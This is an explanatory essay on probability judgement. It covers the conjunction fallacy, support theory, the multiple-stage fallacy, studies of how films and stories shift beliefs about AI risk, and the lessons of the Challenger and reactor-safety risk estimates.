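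Econlib (2006) describes an exercise in which Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities each expert gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had imagined increasingly specific paths, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta then seeking closer ties with the United States. Each path seemed plausible while they were thinking about it, and they found it harder to keep the alternatives in mind. The exercise also made them less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

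The scenarios most distorted the estimates of the experts who usually forecast best. Tetlock called these experts foxes, open-minded people who draw on many ideas, as opposed to hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big theory. Hedgehogs' stubbornness is usually a handicap in forecasting, but here it led them to dismiss the strange scenarios and keep their original estimates. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock's work with the political scientist Ned Lebow on historical reasoning, similarly found that experts committed to a general theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

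Steve LeCompte adds in his review of *Expert Political Judgment* that the inflation grew with the amount of detail, and was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. This makes the error hard to correct afterwards. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and reduce a 30% estimate to 19%, but the estimates for change would still be too high if the exercise had inflated them more than the others. LeCompte says there is limited evidence that scenario exercises harm accuracy. He also notes that experts remembered their own earlier forecasts somewhat more accurately when they worked through how a past situation might have developed.

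Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation for totals like 158%. In this theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, when B is the only alternative, is

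P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Replacing a general description with a list of specific cases, which the theory calls unpacking, tends to increase its support. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two phrases mean the same thing.

Suppose an expert assigns a support of 1 to "Canada breaks up" and 3 to "Canada stays together". She will put the chance of a break-up at 1/4, or 25%. If someone describes several ways Canada could break up, and her support for a break-up rises to 2, her estimate becomes 2/5, or 40%. If someone instead describes several ways Canada could hold together, and her support for that rises from 3 to 6, her estimate falls to 1/7, or about 14%. In both cases her estimate changes even though she has learned nothing about Canada.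 Similarly, someone who reads only about disasters sees the ways things could go wrong described in detail, while the possibility that they go well remains a single phrase.

In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the two probabilities people give in a yes-or-no question sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less. The theory predicts that they always add up to exactly 100%, with an excess only when people judge three or more possibilities. Unpacking is still a well-supported tendency and a good reason to check that a set of estimates adds up, but the theory cannot supply an exact correction.

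### One chain and many routes

Two sums show how large these errors can be. Take a scenario with eight steps, each of which has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole chain is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. A reader who finds every step likely may finish with the impression that the ending is likely too, when the story as written has about a one-in-six chance of coming true. Many detailed scenarios, such as the forecast *AI 2027*, have far more than eight steps.

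Now take a harm that could come about by ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance. The chance that none of them leads to the harm is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. No single route looks very worrying, and a film about any one of them would be a poor forecast, but the harm is more likely than the eight-step story.

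Suppose a woman sees a film about one of the ten routes and comes to think that route is three times as likely as it is, giving it 9% instead of 3%. If she has not thought of the other nine, she will also put the probability of the harm as a whole at 9%, which is about a third of the true figure. A critic who corrects only her estimate for the route in the film will lower both estimates to 3%, making her estimate for the whole harm even less accurate.

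Tversky and Kahneman describe the same asymmetry in planning. A careful plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which are easy to imagine in order. It can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and no single story covers them all. They conclude that people who use scenarios to judge probabilities will tend to rate success as more likely than an equally probable failure.

The second sum depends on the routes being independent. If all ten required the same unlikely event, such as a government ignoring every warning, they would tend to happen together or not at all, and the total could be as low as 3%. If no two could happen together, the total would be 30%. Real dangers usually have some causes in common, so the total should be lower than 26%, by an amount that depends on what the routes share.

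The conjunction rule also sets a lower limit on the probability of a story's ending. If a story that ends in a catastrophe has a 17% chance of coming true, the catastrophe has at least a 17% chance, because it might also happen in other ways. Showing that a detailed scenario is improbable therefore does not show that its ending is improbable. The lower limit holds only if the estimate for the story is sound, and the experiments suggest that the estimate is probably too high.

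### Disputes over the experiments

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that the word "probable" is ambiguous. In everyday speech it can mean "plausible" or "easy to believe", so a student who calls Linda a feminist bank teller may be giving a sensible answer about which description suits her better. "And" also has several everyday meanings. On this view, the students did not read the question as a mathematician would.

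Changing the wording makes a large difference. *So You Think You're a Bayesian* reports a version that asks how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. Only 22% of people gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect with a question about heart attacks. When they asked students what percentage of men had had one, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

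The two sides agree that counts help but disagree about why. Tversky and Kahneman think that counts make it easier to see that one group lies inside the other, while Gigerenzer and his colleagues think that they remove the ambiguity. Jason Collins, who reviews the two sides' 1996 exchange in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathizes with Gigerenzer's general approach but much less with his attempt to discredit the original findings. Both explanations support the same advice for a reader of scenarios, which is to imagine 100 possible futures and count those that contain the ending before counting those that contain the whole plot.

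The flood and Poland experiments avoid one form of the ambiguity. A person who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. But as Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so those who judged the diplomatic break had no reason to read it as "a break without an invasion". The forecasters also chose percentages from a scale, which makes it less likely that they were rating how coherent a story was. We can't rule this out, because testing separate groups doesn't show what each person meant by "probability".

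Tversky and Kahneman used a bet to test for this error without using the word "probable". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence appears, the shorter one has appeared too, so the shorter one is the better bet. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, probably because it had a more typical share of greens. Misreading "probable" or "and" can't explain that choice. However, the experiment does not show how often people make the error outside the laboratory, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce it.

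Using separate groups creates a different difficulty. A scenario can inform readers by mentioning a cause they had overlooked. The students who judged the flood alone may never have thought of earthquakes. Those who read about the earthquake might then have been consistent, since they would have rated the flood as a whole at least 3.1% likely if asked. In that case, the mistake was the 2.2% estimate, and the story corrected an oversight.

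Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Adding a cause had a smaller effect in the oil question than in the Polish one, and Tversky and Kahneman suspect this was because a large fall in oil consumption makes people think of high prices anyway. The explanation is less convincing for the Polish question, because Poland had been under martial law since December 1981 and professional forecasters in July 1982 can hardly have forgotten that the Soviet Union might invade. It fails for Mr F., because the same students saw both statements about him and could compare them directly.

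Tetlock's totals are even harder to explain as learning. An expert who discovers a neglected way for Canada to break up has good reason to raise her estimate of a break-up, but she then has to lower her estimate that the country will hold together by the same amount, so new information can't justify a total of 158%.

Both effects can occur in the same reader, and they call for different corrections. If a scenario mentions a cause she had not considered, she should raise her estimate of the outcome's probability, but only as much as the cause warrants, given that it may never happen. She should not go on to believe the rest of the plot. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

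### Splitting a claim into stages

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can misuse it to make a claim look absurd, by dividing the claim into many stages, giving each a modest probability and multiplying. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Six stages at 50% each multiply to about 1.6%, so a forecaster can reach a figure like Silver's without thinking that Trump would probably fail at any particular stage.

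Trump's win cannot prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky criticizes the method. The first mistake, he says in a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), is to multiply the wrong probabilities. The chance of passing a late stage has to assume that the candidate has already passed all the earlier ones, and a Trump who had won the early primaries would be a much stronger candidate than he seemed in August. If his chances at the six stages were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the result would be about 14%, nearly nine times as high.

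Another mistake is to avoid high probabilities out of modesty. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. An article also called *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks this into roughly an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. A forecaster who refuses to go above 80% at any stage can never give more than 11% to a claim with ten stages, however strong the evidence, yet high figures can seem reckless to someone who has read that people are overconfident. The article warns that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find the trick especially persuasive.

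A critic may also count steps that do not have to happen. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of eight steps in a story about machines taking over has estimated the chance of that particular story. The chance of the harm is higher if the machines could skip two of the steps, or if the same harm could happen another way.

It is still valid to split a claim into stages. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every stage is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, as in the eight-step chain that came to 17%. One way to check a critic's method is to try it on something that did happen. Between President Kennedy's speech of May 1961 and the Moon landing of July 1969, NASA had to develop a giant rocket, learn to join two spacecraft in orbit and build a lander, among much else. A critic who split this work into eight stages and gave each a cautious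 70% chance would have put the chance of a landing at about 6%.

Advocates can use the opposite trick and list many routes to a disaster. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 26%, and with thirty routes it is 60%. Anyone with enough imagination can therefore reach an alarming total if nobody questions the 3%. People easily accept small probabilities one at a time, and Tetlock's experts accepted too many of them without meaning to alarm anyone.

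## How much stories change beliefs about AI

Many specialists think that films have distorted the public's view of AI. The experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular culture polarises opinion and distracts people from what the technology can do now. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if science fiction had not prepared them to. To show that stories change beliefs, researchers have to give a story to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups believe. It isn't enough that people mention *The Terminator* when they talk about AI. Researchers have often run such experiments with stories about health and prejudice, but rarely with stories about AI.

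### Absorption and counter-arguing

Someone reading a leaflet called "Why AI is dangerous" knows that its author wants to persuade her and can look for objections, whereas someone watching a thriller is busy following the plot. Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation", a term from Richard Gerrig's book *Experiencing Narrative Worlds* (1993). Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published a questionnaire to measure it in 2000, and a later short version asks people how far they agree with statements such as "The narrative affected me emotionally". The theory is that absorbed people think of fewer counterarguments, and so are more likely to accept what the story implies.

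*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a story could persuade. People may watch a good drama even if they would avoid its message in any other form, and they may copy characters who do well.

There is little evidence for the theory that stories persuade people by absorbing them. People who are more absorbed in a story may agree with it more, but they may also find it absorbing because they already agreed with it. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies that compared a story with a factual message. Stories had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a ten-point scale of worry about AI had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the advantage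 would be about a third of a point. Absorption explained only 0.01 of the 0.14, or less than a tenth of it. That estimate is rough because only half of the studies measured absorption, but most of the advantage probably came from something else.

### False facts from fiction

Readers can also learn false information from stories. The psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues gave people short stories containing both true and false information, then tested their general knowledge. Appel, Krause and colleagues report in *Meaning Through Fiction* that several such studies found readers used both the correct and the incorrect information to answer questions about the real world. Marsh and Lisa Fazio later found that warning readers about errors in the stories did not solve the problem.

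David Rapp and his colleagues placed the same sort of information in fantastic stories and in more ordinary ones. Readers relied on it in both, but less when the story was fantastic. This suggests that people are less likely to pick up errors from a film about a time-travelling cyborg than from a realistic thriller such as *Contagion*.

These experiments tested readers on questions with a right answer, usually soon after reading. They do not show that a reader who picks up a false detail about computers will also come to expect a war with them. But a viewer who comes to believe from films that engineers can always find the off switch, for example, may judge a real system safer than it is.

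### The average effect of a story

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled 37 results on beliefs, from 7,376 people. The correlation between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it was r = 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Exposure therefore accounted for only about 3% of the variation in beliefs (0.17 squared).

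That makes the effect sound negligible, but it is easier to judge as a difference between two groups. If half the people met the story and half did not, the difference in standard deviations is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35

A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a rise of almost 0.9 points on the ten-point scale of worry. If one person is chosen at random from each group, the one who encountered the story will hold its belief more strongly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if stories had no effect. The correlation does not mean that anyone's estimate of a danger rose by 17 percentage points. The effect is also an average, so it could come from a small change in everyone or a large change in a few people.

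Rahmani and colleagues studied film, television and radio, which are closer to the stories most people know about AI. They pooled 63 comparisons between people randomly assigned to a story and people who got an unrelated message or none. Stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, attitudes by 0.28 and behaviour by 0.21. Programmes made purely to entertain had about the same effect as those made to educate, although the two mostly covered different subjects.

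The setting of the experiment mattered more. Across all outcomes, the average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where people encountered the story in conditions closer to everyday life. An effect of 0.11 is less than a third of a point on the scale of worry, and its margin of error includes zero. Someone watching a film at home is probably more like a participant in a field experiment. Most of the experiments also concerned health or prejudice, and all of them date from 2020 or earlier, so they are indirect evidence of how a film about AI affects its audience today.

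Stories do not seem to change beliefs more than plain information does. Rahmani and colleagues compared stories with factual messages that had the same content and found a difference in their effect on beliefs of 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation. Oschatz and Marker found a difference of 0.02. In research on health campaigns, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 earlier reviews and found that stories were persuasive overall, but that the evidence was mixed when they were compared with statistics.

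An estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is a belief, so a clear table of figures might change it as much as a good film. The film's main advantage may be that it reaches more people. Rahmani and colleagues suggest this, but they could not test it because none of their experiments let people choose between a story and a factual message.

### How long the effect lasts

Studies that measured people's views right after a story found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, and those that waited between a week and two years found 0.20. These figures come largely from different experiments, so comparing them may not show how quickly the effect fades. However, Rahmani and colleagues note that almost all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects found a decline.

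Oschatz and Marker found that stories had an advantage over factual messages of 0.14 at first and 0.16 at follow-up, after an average of about two months. This does not by itself show that the effect of stories lasts, because the gap between two effects can stay the same while both shrink. For example, if a story moves people by 0.40 standard deviations and a leaflet moves them by 0.26, and these effects later fall to 0.20 and 0.06, the gap is still 0.14 even though the story has lost half its effect. For beliefs alone, stories had no clear advantage at either time.

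### Experiments on AI

Most of the experiments on AI used factual texts or talks instead of fiction:

| What people saw | Fiction? | People | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news headlines with opening lines | No | 10,800 | Other people, who saw no headlines |
| A short story about one AI harm | One invented, the others from news reports | 1,794 | The same people beforehand |
| Extracts from three articles on AI dangers | No | 97 | The same people beforehand |
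| A talk and discussion | No | 89 | The same people beforehand |
| A feature film about a robot | Yes | 56 | Other people, who saw a different film |

Comparing people's answers before and after a story is the weaker design. Some people may change their answers because they have had longer to think or have guessed what the researchers hope to find.

In three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed people in the United States and Britain real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February 2024 and by 0.25 points in June, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31 points, which could have been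 chance given how many effects the researchers tested. Hoes and Gilardi also acknowledge that the capability question may have mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

The experiments mainly tested whether fear of extinction distracts people from present harms, as the idea of a finite pool of worry would predict. They found no consistent sign of this. In May 2024, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment in June found no significant difference. These experiments measured only what people said during one survey, so worry may still be limited over months or years.

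The experiment with short stories covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Researchers wrote two versions of each story, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Every story made readers more concerned, but those about a single victim had more effect, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling was the invented one, about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Concern is partly a feeling, and a reader can feel more concerned about one victim without changing her estimate of how many there will be. These results may therefore be consistent with the finding that statistics change beliefs more than stories do.

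Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave one group of readers a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about severe risks. Afterwards the readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for whole hypotheses, were about 147,000 for the society question and about 37 for safety testing, meaning the answers were that many times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence of a change is, not how large the change was. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to *The Terminator*.

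The main part of that experiment compared texts that described AI in human terms with texts that did not. Among 718 readers, the wording made little or no difference to most answers. This result is some evidence against Ball's concern about a report that called AI agents "recruiters", although a single reading session cannot rule out an effect from years of such language.

At a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

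The mean rose much less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The difference is largely due to the answer options. People chose from bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its band. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order of size, so a few people moving up a band can raise the median by 20 points. Between the two surveys, 54 people gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

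The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which fits with a reading trial on AI experts that found no significant effect. But ten people are too few to show much, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title. There was also no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the survey. The survey is decent evidence that a persuasive talk can raise newcomers' estimates by the end of an evening, but it does not show what they thought a month later.

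A story can also make a danger feel closer without changing opinions of it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised AI simulations of two distant policy risks, one involving satellites and the other science funding. The simulations made the risks feel 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer than an expert-written story did, but their effect on attitudes was less reliable, possibly because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If so, a story about AI may change fewer minds in late 2026 than it would have before ChatGPT made the subject familiar.

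Some campaigners also doubt that alarm lasts. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they favour talking about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Experiments with films

Few experiments have shown people an actual film about AI. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief and his robot carer, or a film about a man who says he has invented a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots could do for elderly people, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. Viewers found the two films equally absorbing, so absorption alone cannot explain the difference.

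The film had much less effect on whether the students would use a robot carer. The difference was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Appel and colleagues did not ask about catastrophe. The robot in the film is also friendly, and the researchers accept that a story about dangerous technology might have had a more negative influence.

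In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition. They also asked half the sample beforehand which science fiction films they had seen, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the film questions came first.

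This study tested the effect of reminders, since participants didn't watch anything. A more direct experiment, which none of these studies ran, would randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or an unrelated thriller, and ask them to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe before watching, immediately afterwards and six months later.

### Whether films explain the public's fear

Surveys of what people have watched give conflicting results. In Carpenter and Young's survey, heavy viewers were more hostile to autonomous weapons, but *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary results in which people who had seen more robot films liked robots more. In a survey of 379 people aged 60 to 86, reported by Penn State, those who felt more sympathy for a film robot, such as the one in *Wall-E*, also felt more positive about real ones. These correlations do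 not show that films change attitudes, because people who already like robots may choose to watch films about them and may find the robots in them more sympathetic. The market reaction to the Citrini essay, a fictional scenario about AI and the economy, is also hard to interpret, because there was no comparison market whose investors had not read it.

Interviews give a better idea of how people use films when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, and 50 of them brought up science fiction without being asked. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." But only two thought science fiction was highly realistic. Most thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it greatly, and many placed its disasters one or two centuries away. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that a film can come to mind even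 when people don't believe it.

The students could easily describe a terrible future, often with a film as shorthand, but struggled to describe a good one in any detail. Films may therefore influence what people can imagine more than what they expect. The students interviewed in 2024 and 2025 relied less on films than those interviewed before ChatGPT, because they could draw on their own experience of AI. The sample was small and young, and people can misjudge what has influenced them.

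This evidence does not fully support the common claim that the public fears AI because of films. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and their most pressing concerns included bias, misinformation and job losses. If films like *The Terminator* had set their priorities, we would expect them to worry most about machines taking over. When Carpenter and Young asked people to explain their views on autonomous weapons, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

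The experiments also leave open the possibility that films have shaped beliefs about AI. Their control groups consist of people who grew up with hostile robots on screen, so the experiments can measure only the effect of one more story. The previous hundred stories could have had a much larger effect, or the first few may have had most of the effect. To measure the total effect, researchers would need a control group that had never come across the idea of a killer robot, and Vicsek and Pinter's interviews suggest that even people who avoid the films have come across it.

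## How specialists reach a risk estimate, and where it breaks

When there have been enough past accidents, a specialist can estimate the risk by counting them. For a rarer accident, she has to calculate the odds from the failure rates of the parts, extrapolate a trend from the cases she has seen, or rely on her own judgement. Specialists in spaceflight and nuclear power have tried all these methods, sometimes badly, and their record helps to show which ones could work for AI.

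### Counting past accidents

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes a disagreement inside NASA over the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

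A safety officer had studied the record of earlier rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for the higher failure rate of new designs and estimated about 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought very careful inspection might lower this to just under 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. The shuttle had two booster rockets, which doubled the chance that one would fail.

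NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no people. NASA argued in a February 1985 document that because the shuttle had a crew, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials' objection was reasonable, since engineers take more care over a rocket with people on board. But the extra care would have had to make failures 2,000 times rarer to reduce the risk from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000.

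*Challenger* exploded on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing a shuttle by then was about 22%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, the chance was about 0.025%. A loss was nearly 900 times as likely under the first figure, so a single accident was very strong evidence against the second. It was much weaker evidence that 1 in 100 was exactly right, because a risk of 1 in 50 would have made an early loss even more likely. Feynman interviewed engineers after the explosion, when hindsight may have made them more pessimistic, but it could not have changed the count of failed rockets.

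The disagreement was not simply between engineers and managers. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

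The manufacturer's engineers put the risk of engine failure over 30 times lower than NASA's own engineers did. Feynman again based his estimate on the failure record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, enough for about 500 missions, would bring at least one more surprise, which gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission before he added known but unsolved problems.

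There is no such count for AI catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the warnings before *Challenger*, argues that the two cases differ only in degree. The shuttle engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed estimates because they cannot avoid a decision. That is true, but the difference is large, because the rocket engineers could check their guesses against 2,900 flights.

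### Fault trees

By the mid-1970s, large commercial reactors in the United States had run for a total of about 200 years without a core meltdown. This record was weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a record with no meltdowns was 99% likely, but even at 1 in 200 it was 37% likely.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, experts polled in 1957 guessed that the chance of a major accident was around one in a million per reactor per year, and the government's Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, adds that some of the experts refused to give a number for fear of lending credibility to the idea that such a number existed.

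In 1975, the year it took over the regulation of reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a far more ambitious attempt, the *Reactor Safety Study*. Sixty people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, even though they may never have seen the whole system fail.

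Suppose a cooling system has two pumps but needs only one, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. Suppose the system also depends on a single valve that sticks 1 time in 500. The system then fails about 1 time in 480, almost always because of the valve. An engineer who sees this will add a second valve before a third pump, and she would do so even if all the failure rates were somewhat wrong.

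Multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts understates the risk when one cause can disable several of them, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both pumps. If one pump failure in ten has a shared cause, the chance of losing both pumps is about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000. In the 1960s, a contractor calculated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Bartel reports that the Atomic Energy Commission blamed the uncertainty on these common causes.

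Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980. They expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. They estimated the chance that an accident at any of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteor would. The team acknowledged they could not prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed anything important.

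Critics objected strongly, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but found that the study had handled earthquakes, fires and human error poorly and had been too optimistic about evacuations. According to the NRC's statement on the review, the group could not determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

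Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had singled out as important. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock concludes that fault trees were good at finding unexpected weaknesses, but could give realistic odds only if engineers had enough data and enough imagination to think of the important ways a system could fail. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the Lewis review with the electricity industry's own, judged that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If so, the critics were right about the false precision, but the study had exaggerated the danger.

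A fault tree for AI catastrophe would need failure rates that nobody has, both for things like a government's response to a warning and for AI models that companies replace every few months. Drawing the tree could still be worthwhile, because it would show which safeguards depend on the same assumption.

### Extending a trend

Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's O-rings on several flights before *Challenger*, in one case eroding a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it hasn't fallen down, because the beam was never supposed to crack.

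Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, a curve that engineers had fitted to earlier data. In the model, erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. The data points ranged from half to twice the values on the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. The model also left out the effect of cold, which stiffened the rings on the morning of the launch, and a curve that fits past flights well can still fail on the first flight that differs from them in some way the model omits.

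Each safe return of the space shuttle made the next launch easier to approve. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Forecasters who extend curves of AI progress face a similar difficulty. The curves may continue, but the models that have done little harm so far lacked the abilities the curves predict, so their record is weak evidence that more capable models will be safe.

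### When to trust trained intuition

Some experts judge well without being able to explain how. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. The nurses could not at first say what they had noticed, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

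Daniel Kahneman spent his career exposing the errors of experts, while Gary Klein spent his admiring the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse on a busy ward can learn to recognize infections in babies, because the signs are regular and the nurse sees many cases and soon learns how they turn out. Future share prices lack such regular signs, because any sign that the public could read would already have changed the price.

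People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he was often right. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands, so he was giving them the disease. Feedback misled officials in a different way before the *Challenger* disaster, because each damaged O-ring that held seemed to confirm that damage was acceptable.

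An expert's confidence does not show whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often comes from how well the information fits together, even when the information is weak. They also stress that a person can be expert in one part of a job and not in another. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

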